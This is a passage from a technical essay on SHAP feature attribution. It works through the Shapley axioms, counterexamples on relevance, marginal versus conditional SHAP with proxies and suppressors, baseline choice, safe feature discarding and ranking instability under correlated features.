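*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with two small trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B adds 10 for a cough, so cough matters more in it. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives fever 30 in both trees, and gives cough 30 in tree A and 35 in tree B. The older Saabas method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. Tree A splits on fever first and tree B on cough first, so the Saabas credit for cough falls from 40 to 25 even though cough matters more in tree B. Two common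 global scores, which count a feature's splits or add up the error they remove, also rank fever above cough in tree B.

The monotonicity guarantee applies to signed SHAP values in a single row. If a change to the model raises a feature's SHAP value from $-1$ to $-0.5$, monotonicity holds, but the absolute value falls from $1$ to $0.5$.

Young's 1985 theorem, which Lundberg and Lee rely on, needs symmetry, although they state that symmetry is redundant in their setting. For example, a method that reveals the features in a fixed order and credits each with the change it makes has local accuracy, missingness and monotonicity. But in the two-coin example it gives 0 to one coin and 0.5 to the other, while SHAP gives 0.25 to each. With symmetry added, the null-player axiom follows from the other properties. A feature that never makes a difference contributes what it would in a game where all coalitions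 have the same value, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, gives it the same credit in both games. In the constant game, the credits sum to zero by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so each is zero.

The uniqueness theorem applies to a given value function $v$. Lundberg and Lee state that their version holds for one chosen way of representing missing features. Marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP are Shapley values of different games, so both satisfy all the axioms and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The theorem also doesn't involve a data-generating process, outcome or sample. Its null player is a feature that never changes $v$, and whether a noise feature is a null player depends on how $v$ is defined.

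### Why an unused feature gets zero

Marginal SHAP turns the null-player axiom into a statement about the function. When feature $j$ joins a subset $S$, the change in the value function is

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\,x_j,\,X_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,\,X_j,\,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

where lower-case letters are values from the row to explain and capitals are values from a random baseline row. The two inputs to $f$ differ only in feature $j$. If $f$ does not use that feature, the difference is zero for each baseline row, so every term of the Shapley formula is zero. The argument holds for any correlation among the features and any number of baseline rows. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this property as "uninformativeness" and limits it to marginal SHAP, since conditional SHAP can credit an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

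The function must not use feature $j$ at any of the synthetic rows in the calculation, including combinations of values that never occur in the data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call such a feature a global functional null, meaning that changing it alone does not change the output anywhere in the input space. This condition is stronger than being a noise feature. If two columns are exact copies, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to whichever one appears in the function's formula. The regression function $\mu_0$ cannot determine which one that is, because $E[Y\mid X=x]$ is undefined for combinations that never occur.

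### Relevance as sufficiency for a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that SHAP gives credit to irrelevant features even in simple cases with independent inputs. They define relevance for one prediction at a time. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. They expect every irrelevant feature to have a SHAP value of zero and every relevant feature to have a non-zero one.

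One of their examples has three binary features. The output is $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$, so $x_1$ works as a switch. All eight inputs are equally likely. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the features $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ guarantee it. No other minimal set does, so feature 3 is irrelevant to this prediction. The SHAP calculation needs the average output for each set of known features:

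| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Feature 3 raises the average by 1/4 when it comes first and by 1/4 when it follows feature 2 alone. It makes no difference once feature 1 is known. Its SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_3=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot 0+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot 0=\tfrac18.$$

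The opposite mismatch occurs at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Here the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant, but feature 1 has a SHAP value of exactly zero.

Neither result contradicts the null-player axiom, because the function uses all three features. Sufficiency concerns which feature values guarantee one prediction, while SHAP measures how much a feature moves the expected output on average, including when the switch's position is still unknown. In that case, learning that $x_3=1$ raises the expected output. The zero for feature 1 at (1, 1, 1) is also reasonable, since flipping the switch there would leave the output at 1. *MinShap* (2026) draws a related distinction between measuring how much a feature contributes (attribution) and deciding whether it is redundant given the rest (selection).

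A feature can get a SHAP value of zero even when it guarantees the prediction, as *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows with a two-feature example. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is $1-6\alpha$ if $x_2=0$ and $1+2\alpha$ if $x_2=1$, where $\alpha$ is any positive number. The four inputs are equally likely. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0 while feature 2 gets $\alpha$. The average output is $1-\alpha$, so learning $x_1$ first raises the prediction by $\alpha$. Learning $x_2$ first raises the prediction to $1+\alpha$, and learning $x_1$ then lowers it by $\alpha$. The two changes for feature 1 average to zero however large $\alpha$ is, so the zero does not mean that feature 1 had no bearing on this prediction.

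Such cases also occur beyond tiny Boolean functions. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that they exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. Létoffé and colleagues show that they also occur in regression models, including ones whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) challenges defenders of SHAP to identify families of classifiers for which SHAP values provably do not mislead.

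This challenge can be answered for global importance. If changing feature $j$ alone changes the prediction in some row, then the other features together are not sufficient in that row, so every sufficient set must contain $j$ and the feature is relevant there. If changing $j$ never changes the prediction, no minimal sufficient set contains it. A feature is therefore irrelevant in every possible row exactly when the function does not use it. When features are independent, the mean-square identity in the previous section implies that the unused features are also exactly those with a mean absolute SHAP of zero. In the switch example, mean absolute SHAP is 1/8 for feature 1 and 1/4 for each of the others. In the two-feature example, it is $\alpha$ for feature 1 and $2\alpha$ for feature 2. The counterexamples concern single rows, so they don't show that SHAP fails to separate used from unused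 features over a whole population.

The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, set $v(S)=1$ if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and $v(S)=0$ otherwise. For the switch at (1, 0, 1), this gives 1/2 to each of features 1 and 2 and zero to feature 3. The new scores satisfy the same axioms as SHAP, so the axioms can't be used to choose between them. The new scores also ignore how much the output changes, except through a threshold that the user chooses for regression models.

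Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, measuring agreement among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.00 for a neural network on images of digits to 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset. They conclude that the scores have essentially no correlation, which fits most of the datasets but not the decision trees. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other when they measure different kinds of relevance. By that standard, low agreement here does not show that either method is wrong.

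### Zero in every row of the data

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether a feature can be dropped if its mean absolute SHAP is zero. In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring. The function varies with both coordinates on the ring, but the marginal SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero everywhere on it. SHAP evaluates the function on synthetic rows that combine coordinates from different points, and many of these rows fall in the hole or outside the ring. The function's values there don't affect predictions for real data, so the researchers could choose them freely. They used a linear program to find values that make the first coordinate's SHAP values zero.

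The same thing can happen with four rows of data. Let $x_1$ be a temperature change of $-2$, $-1$, $1$ or $2$ degrees, all equally likely, and let $x_2$ be a flag that equals 1 if the change is two degrees in either direction and 0 otherwise. For rows that occur in the data, the model outputs $+1$ for a rise and $-1$ for a fall. For rows with the wrong flag, which never occur, it outputs $-3$ for a rise and $+3$ for a fall. The table covers the rises, and the falls have the same numbers with opposite signs.

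| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Occurs in the data? | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | No | −3 | −2 | −1 |

For the row (1, 0), the average prediction is 0. If only $x_1=1$ is known, marginal SHAP draws the flag at random, so the prediction is the average of 1 and $-3$, which is $-1$. If only $x_2=0$ is known, rises and falls balance and the prediction is 0. Feature 1 changes the prediction by $-1$ when it comes first (from 0 to $-1$) and by $+1$ when it comes last (from 0 to 1), so its SHAP value, the average of the two changes, is zero.

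In the data, the temperature change alone determines the output, and the flag is a noise feature. Marginal SHAP nevertheless gives all the credit to the flag and none to the temperature change, even though the model's predictions and the SHAP calculation are both correct. The null-player axiom does not prevent this because the model uses the flag on rows that never occur. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a function does not use a feature if and only if that feature is uninformative given the others. One condition is that the other features do not determine the feature in question, and the flag violates it.

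How often trained models behave this way is unknown. Ordinary training neither encourages nor prevents such extreme values away from the data. Someone could also build such a model on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to earlier work that disguised an unfair model as a fair one by manipulating its values away from the data.

### What the theorem guarantees

The solution is to look at SHAP values on the rows that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all combinations of values that are possible for each feature separately, which is the support of the product distribution. They prove that a function does not use feature $j$ anywhere on the extended support if and only if the SHAP value of $j$ is zero at every point of it. In the temperature example, the SHAP value of $-2$ for $x_1$ in the last two rows of the table shows that the function depends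 on $x_1$.

For independent features, the data already cover the extended support, and the mean-square identity gives the same conclusion. The theorem is new for dependent features, where that identity fails. In the proof, the SHAP value is the difference between two weighted averages, $\phi_j=A_jf-B_jf$. The first averages $v(S\cup\{j\})$ over the subsets $S$ of the other features, and the second averages $v(S)$. Since $B_jf$ never depends on $x_j$, a SHAP value of zero everywhere means that $A_jf$ does not depend on $x_j$ either.

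The remaining step is to show that $A_j$ cannot remove $f$'s dependence on $x_j$. This is easy when the features are independent, because $A_j$ only divides each component that contains $j$ by the number of features in that component. When the features are dependent, the result of the averaging steps depends on their order, and the components no longer separate as neatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that handles operations whose order matters, to prove that every eigenvalue of $A_j$ is still at least $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. $A_j$ is therefore invertible and cannot turn a function that uses $x_j$ into one that does not.

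Correlation alone therefore does not make an exact zero misleading. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99 can still take any combination of values, so if a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere, the function does not use that feature. But real scores are small rather than zero, and with such a high correlation, very few data points fall where the SHAP value might be large.

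### How much a small SHAP value can hide

For independent features, a short calculation bounds what a small value can conceal. Let $g$ be the function that remains after averaging $f$ over $x_j$. It is the best approximation to $f$ without that feature, and it consists of all the components that do not contain $j$. The variance lost by dropping $j$ is the total variance of the components that do. No component has more than $d$ features, so

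$$E\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]=\sum_{S\ni j}\operatorname{Var}(f_S)\;\le\; d^2\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{|S|^2}=d^2\,E\bigl[\phi_j(X)^2\bigr].$$

The lost variance is at most $d^2$ times the feature's mean squared SHAP value. The bound is exact for a single interaction among all $d$ features, where SHAP splits importance among the most features. If the function has no interactions among more than $k$ features, the same steps give $k^2$ instead of $d^2$.

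Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their version for mean absolute SHAP. If $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and the mean absolute SHAP of $j$ under the product distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use $j$ approximates $f$ with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. Their proof also uses the mean squared SHAP value, which is at most the mean absolute value because each SHAP value of such a function is at most 1 in size.

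That last step makes the bound much looser. For example, suppose a model predicts a probability from 20 features, one of which has a SHAP value of $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ in every row. The bound from mean absolute SHAP is $400\times0.001=0.4$, which is useless because no function between 0 and 1 has a variance above 0.25. The bound from mean squared SHAP is $400\times0.000001=0.0004$, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.02 in the predicted probability. If the model has only main effects and pairwise interactions, the typical error is at most 0.002. Anyone who wants to use SHAP to discard features should therefore record both the mean squared and the mean absolute value.

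Under the product distribution, the loss from dropping several features together is also at most the sum of the losses from dropping each one separately, because dropping them together removes only the components that contain at least one of them. This bound can fail on the original data when features overlap. If two columns are copies and the model averages them, the predictions can be preserved when either column is dropped, but not when both are.

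### Permuting the columns

Sampling from the product distribution requires no new data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data table independently, which preserves the values in each column but breaks the links between columns. They then run the standard SHAP software, taking both the rows to explain and the baseline rows from the shuffled table, and average the absolute SHAP values as usual.

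They also prove a version of the theorem for Kernel SHAP. If the mean absolute Kernel SHAP value on the shuffled table is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature approximates $f$ with a mean squared error below $d^2(\varepsilon+\eta)$. Here $\eta$ is the gap between the computed values and the values that Kernel SHAP approaches as the sample grows. The result doesn't require Kernel SHAP to be close to the exact SHAP values, which is useful because the approximation can be poor. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact values on six small Boolean datasets, the software ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases.

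The guarantee is weaker for dependent features because it concerns the average error over shuffled rows. If no combination of values is more than $C$ times as common in the data as in the shuffled table, the average error on the data is at most $C$ times the average error on the shuffled rows. For two copies of a column with 100 equally common values, $C$ is 100. For two copies of a continuous column, no finite $C$ exists, so a small error on the shuffled rows doesn't guarantee a small error on the data.

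A small score after shuffling is evidence that the function hardly uses a feature, but a large score may come entirely from rows that never occur. In the temperature example, shuffling makes all eight combinations equally common, and both features then have a mean absolute SHAP of 1. That score is a good reason to keep the temperature change, but the flag gets the same score even though real predictions do not need it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the procedure as a correction for people who already use SHAP to remove features, not as a first choice, since better methods exist.

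### What one explanation reveals about a deep tree

The discarding theorem uses SHAP values from many rows. A single row tells far less, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of functions $\mathcal F$ that is known to contain the model $f$, and a point $x_0$ with a known prediction $f(x_0)$. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be the functions in the class that make the same prediction at $x_0$, and let $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ be those that also have the same SHAP values there. The explanation is informative for sample size $n$ if

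$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(\mathcal G)=E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr].$$

The quantity $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The points $x_i$ are drawn at random from the data distribution, and each label $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An explanation can rule out many functions and still be uninformative in this sense if the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the original class could.

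Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, if the data distribution has a density. This holds for every tree, point and sample size. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the average of the function and on its values at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. Random points from a continuous distribution almost never share a coordinate with $x_0$, so a deep enough tree can put each sample point in its own tiny leaf, give it any label, and still have the required SHAP values at $x_0$.

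SHAP values can be accurate and still uninformative. The same result holds for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though marginal SHAP recovers the height of each curve at $x_0$ exactly, up to a constant. Because these curves can jump anywhere, their heights at one point can't be used to infer their heights elsewhere. SHAP values from many rows would trace out the curves, but the definition does not cover that use.

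For trees with a fixed maximum depth $K$, the explanation is informative once the sample is large enough. The proof uses at least $2^K$ points, which is 64 for a single tree of depth six. But a boosted model that sums 100 such trees is equivalent to one tree of depth up to 600, for which the proof could need $2^{600}$ points, so the guarantee is of no practical use there. Restricting the model also doesn't help when parts of the input space contain no data. Günther and colleagues give an example where the data lie only on the diagonal of a known grid, and the functions are constant on each cell and average zero over the data. The cells away from the diagonal can take whatever values produce the required explanation, as in the ring example, so the SHAP values at a point are again uninformative about the predictions on the data.

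## What happens when features are correlated?

When features are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP agree, and the SHAP values of the true regression function separate signal from noise exactly. The two versions differ when features are correlated, most clearly for proxies and suppressors, which are simple enough to work out by hand.

### A signal feature and its proxy

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, and let the function be $f(x) = x_1$. Feature 1 is signal and feature 2 is its proxy. The SHAP calculation needs the prediction for each set of known features:

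| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | $0$ | $x_1$ | $0$ | $x_1$ |
| Conditional SHAP | $0$ | $x_1$ | $\rho x_2$ | $x_1$ |

The rows differ only when feature 2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then averages $x_1$ over everybody, which gives zero. Conditional SHAP averages it over the cases with that value of $x_2$, which gives $\rho x_2$ for standard normal features. With two features, each order has a weight of one half, so the proxy gets

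$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_2^{\text{marginal}} &= \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = 0, \\
\phi_2^{\text{conditional}} &= \tfrac12(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Feature 1 gets the rest of the prediction, which is $x_1$ in the marginal version and $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ in the conditional version.

With $\rho = 0.9$, the mean absolute conditional SHAP values are 0.50 for feature 1 and 0.36 for the proxy. The proxy never ranks above feature 1, because their mean squared values, $\tfrac14\rho^2$ for the proxy and $1 - \tfrac34\rho^2$ for feature 1, are equal only when the correlation is perfect. But the proxy can rank above other signal features. If the function is $x_1 + 0.3x_3$ and feature 3 is independent of the other two, feature 3 has a mean absolute value of 0.24, below the proxy's 0.36. Conditional SHAP therefore fails both strict separation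 and the weaker ranking requirement in this example, even though the function is known exactly, while marginal SHAP meets both.

That success depends on having the right function. With $\rho = 0.99$, the mean squared difference between the signal feature $x_1$ and its proxy $x_2$ is only $2(1-\rho) = 0.02$, so a fitted model that uses the proxy instead of the signal feature predicts almost as well. For that model, marginal SHAP gives the proxy all the credit and the signal feature none, while conditional SHAP still gives the signal feature $\rho x_1/2$.

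Conditional SHAP can give no credit to an unused feature that depends on a used one. Mougan and colleagues take a linear model that uses only $x_1$, which equals $-2$, $-1$, $1$ or $2$ with equal probability, and let $x_2 = x_1^2$. The conditional SHAP value of $x_2$ is $\tfrac12\beta_1 E[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2]$, where $\beta_1$ is the coefficient of $x_1$. For any value of $x_2$, $x_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the SHAP value is always zero, even though $x_2$ determines exactly how far the prediction is from its average.

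### Suppressors

In the suppressor example from the first section, the outcome is $y = z$ and the features are $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is the disturbance. The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$. Suppose $z$ and $d$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations $1$ and $\sigma$. Marginal SHAP then assigns $z + d$ to $x_1$ and $-d$ to the suppressor, $x_2$.

Conditional SHAP needs the average of $z$ given each feature alone. This is $x_1/(1+\sigma^2)$ given the first feature and zero given the suppressor, because $d$ is independent of $z$. The suppressor's value is therefore

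$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12\left(z - \frac{x_1}{1+\sigma^2}\right).$$

These formulas give the following mean absolute SHAP values:

| Standard deviation of $d$ | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.39 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP both give the suppressor $x_2$ a nonzero score, although it is independent of $y$ at every size of the disturbance. The marginal score grows without limit as the disturbance grows, but the conditional score never exceeds 0.4.

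Crediting $x_2$ is an error only if a feature must be associated with the outcome by itself to count as important. Under the regression-function definition, $x_2$ is signal, so a score of zero would be wrong. With $\sigma = 3$, the best predictor that uses $x_2$ explains all of the variance of $y$, while the best predictor without it explains only 10%.

In the conditional version of the functional decomposition, the suppressor $x_2$ has a main effect of zero because knowing $x_2$ alone does not change the expected outcome. All its credit comes from its interaction with $x_1$. Reporting the main effect and the interaction separately shows that $x_2$ helps predict the outcome only in combination with $x_1$, which a single SHAP value can't show.

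Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested explanation methods on images that contain suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with one or two small block shapes on a background. The shapes determine the class, so their pixels are the ground truth. Some images have a white noise background with independent pixels. In others, smoothing makes nearby background pixels similar, so the pixels beside a shape carry information about the noise on top of it. A classifier can use them to cancel that noise. Consistent with this, the linear classifier was 90% accurate with white noise and 100% accurate with the smooth background, although the shapes had less weight in the smooth images.

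Clark and colleagues applied sixteen methods, including SHAP, to three kinds of classifier and scored how well the importance maps matched the shapes. The smooth background made the scores worse in most settings. In two of the four classification tasks, a simple edge-detection filter, which ignores the classifier, beat nearly all the methods on smooth backgrounds. Clark and colleagues attribute the decline to suppressors. But they count every background pixel as unimportant, even those the best classifier would use, so some of the decline may come from their definition of importance rather than from maps that misdescribe the classifier. The methods performed similarly in most settings, so the problem is not specific to SHAP.

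### True to the model or true to the data?

The proxy example is central to a dispute about which version of SHAP is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They explain a model by asking what it would output if an input were set to a given value. Setting one input of a model does not change the others, so the other inputs should keep their own distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object that the conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores. This objection is strongest for decisions about individuals. If a bank's model is $f(x) = x_1$, an applicant who changes only $x_2$ will get the same decision, so an explanation that credits $x_2$ would mislead them.

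*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) defends conditional SHAP. When features depend on each other, different formulas can give the same predictions, and marginal SHAP depends on the formula. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2024) gives an example in which $X_1 = 2X_2$, like a price in two currencies. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$ for every row that can occur. For the row (2, 1), marginal SHAP gives the two features 20 and 1 in the first model, but 2 and 19 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 10.5 in both models, because either feature is enough to determine the prediction. Which formula a model learns is an accident of training, so it doesn't matter to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome.

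Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in boosted-tree models of bicycle rentals and incomes. In the bicycle data, actual and "feels-like" temperature have a correlation of 0.99, but marginal SHAP gave actual temperature a much higher score. The income data included weekly working time in both hours and minutes, and marginal SHAP gave all the credit to hours. An approximation to conditional SHAP credited both columns, but not equally, whereas exact conditional SHAP would have given them equal credit.

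Redundant features need not receive equal credit. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose that if one feature becomes a copy of another, deleting the copy's score should leave the same explanation as if the copy did not exist. An equal split breaks this rule because deleting the copy's score removes half the credit.

#### The cost of each version

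Marginal SHAP must evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience. The model's outputs there can hide a feature that matters for real predictions, as in the previous section's temperature example. Zhao and colleagues measured how common such combinations are by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. They counted a synthetic row as unrealistic if it scored below 0.3.

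| How the unknown features are drawn | Unrealistic rows, bicycle data | Unrealistic rows, income data |
|---|---|---|
| Together, from real rows (marginal SHAP) | 54% | 45% |
| From a single baseline row | 67% | 76% |
| Each one independently | 76% | 69% |
| Uniformly over each feature's range | 87% | 90% |

The exact percentages depend on the classifier and the threshold, but marginal SHAP clearly relies heavily on extrapolation in both datasets. Independent draws, which are closest to the column shuffling described in the previous section, increase the extrapolation. But a large share of unrealistic rows doesn't by itself show that the SHAP values are wrong. Zhao and colleagues treat conditional SHAP as the target and call any systematic departure from it a bias, which defenders of marginal SHAP would not accept.

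Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic rows in principle, but an analyst must estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, and often few or no rows match the known values. Zhao and colleagues use the model $10x_2$ with two independent features and 100 rows of data, including an outlier at (5, 1). No other row has $x_1 = 5$, so the estimated average prediction given that value is the outlier's own prediction, 10. Feature 1 therefore appears to raise the prediction from 0 to 10 when it is added first, and it makes no difference when it is added second. Its SHAP value is the average of these two effects, 5, but the correct value is zero because feature 1 is pure noise.

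More data do not always remove this error. Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature to both real datasets. Its values were near 0 in 99.9% of rows and near 10 in the rest. They estimated conditional SHAP with a second model, trained to reproduce the first model's predictions when some features are hidden. The noise feature received high importance in rows where its value was near 10. The training sets had about 15,000 and 33,000 rows, so only about 15 and 33 rows had such values, and the second model could easily overfit them. Marginal SHAP was much less sensitive to sample size and stabilized after about 1,000 rows.

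Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene experiments appear in the first section, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. This is sensible for explanations in general, but the two versions fail differently at separating signal from noise. Marginal SHAP gets closer to the right answer as the model's fit improves, if each feature varies enough in the data while the others stay fixed. Conditional SHAP gives credit to a proxy even with a perfect model and unlimited data, so a positive score can't show that a feature is signal.

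### The choice of baseline

The baseline distribution also affects SHAP values. Herren and colleagues computed them at the point (1, 1, 1) for several functions and four baselines. Two of the functions are

$$-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -2\sin(x_1) + 1.5|x_2| + 0.125x_3^2.$$

The correlated baseline has correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75 between the features, and the local baseline has a standard deviation of 0.25 around the point itself.

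| Baseline | Linear: $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Non-linear: $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standard normal | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.68 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Correlated normal | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 | −0.78 | −0.48 | −0.13 |
| Local | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Single row of zeros | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.68 | 1.50 | 0.12 |

In the linear function, feature 2 has three times the coefficient of feature 3. It gets three times as much credit as feature 3 with the independent baseline, but almost none with the correlated one. Conditioning causes this change, not correlation alone. For a linear function, marginal SHAP values depend on the baseline only through the features' means, which are zero in both cases, so marginal SHAP would still give −2, 1.5 and 0.5 with the correlated baseline.

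However, marginal SHAP still depends on the choice of baseline. In the non-linear function, feature 2 gets 1.50 against a baseline of zero but only 0.31 against a standard normal baseline, because the average of $|X_2|$ under that distribution is about 0.8. The local baseline is the extreme case, because its mean equals the point being explained and every feature of a linear function therefore gets exactly zero. If an analyst centred a new local baseline on each row, mean absolute SHAP for a linear function would be zero for both signal and noise features.

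Herren and colleagues conclude that the baseline is part of what SHAP estimates, so we can't choose which Shapley values to use on mathematical grounds alone. Any claim that a feature's SHAP value is zero should therefore specify the baseline. For global importance, a baseline that covers the whole population is safer than a local one.

### A simulation with a proxy, a mixture and a noise feature

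*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with eight features whose roles are known. Two have linear effects, one has a symmetric non-linear effect, and two matter through their interaction. The other three are a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of other features and a noise feature. Kim and colleagues computed exact SHAP values for the known response, which rules out errors from a fitted model or an approximation. They repeated this 100 times with 2,500 rows, using 1,200 of them for the explanations.

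In each repetition, Kim and colleagues selected the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and used them to fit a linear regression to the response. The coefficients of the truly linear features always had the correct sign. But about 56% of the selected features had no clear positive or negative direction, and the rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size was only 0.46. They explain that proxies, redundant features and features in interactions can have high SHAP importance without a clear linear effect.

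A signal feature can lack a direction. If $x_1$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x_1^2$ depends strongly on it, but the best linear coefficient is zero. Three of the five signal features in the simulation have symmetric or interaction effects, so they could easily account for many of the features without a direction. The published summary pools all the selected features and does not score the proxy, the mixture or the noise feature separately. The simulation therefore shows that SHAP importance and direction differ, but not how often SHAP selects a noise feature. If the response formula does not contain the proxy, the proxy's marginal SHAP value is exactly zero, and only conditional SHAP could rank it highly.

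### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlation also makes fitted models unstable. Kim and colleagues consider the function $x_1 + x_2$ with two standardized features of correlation $\rho$. If the estimated covariances between the features and the response are off by $\delta$ in opposite directions, the coefficients are off by $\delta/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 changes the coefficients from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. The predictions hardly change, but marginal SHAP attributes the entire effect to feature 1.

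Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid the consequences of this instability. Each trained model $f$ gives feature $j$ a global importance $\varphi_j(f)$, such as mean absolute SHAP. They define three desirable properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, the ranking for model $f$ puts $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
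- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one trained model gives the first more importance and another gives the second more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the term for many different models predicting about equally well. The proof takes a few lines, and they have checked it in the proof language Lean. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Completeness requires it to put one of the two features, say $j$, above the other, $k$. Stability requires the same order for every model. But some model gives $k$ more importance, and faithfulness requires the ranking to put $k$ above $j$ for that model, which is a contradiction.

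The argument does not use the Shapley formula, so it applies to any importance score. Caraker and colleagues report that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help when the features have equal causal effects. For example, take a fitted model $ax_1 + bx_2$ whose features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The mean squared marginal SHAP values of the two features differ by $a^2 - b^2$, and the conditional ones differ by $(a^2 - b^2)(1-\rho^2)$. Conditional SHAP shrinks the gap but ranks the features in the same order as marginal SHAP, so its ranking flips whenever the marginal ranking does.

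#### When a flip is unavoidable

The theorem applies only where its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that the Rashomon property is inevitable for any positive correlation if the training algorithm is random and treats the features symmetrically. They infer in their proof that each order of the two features then has a probability of one half. This step also requires the data-generating process to stay the same when the features are swapped, which is not true of a signal feature and its proxy.

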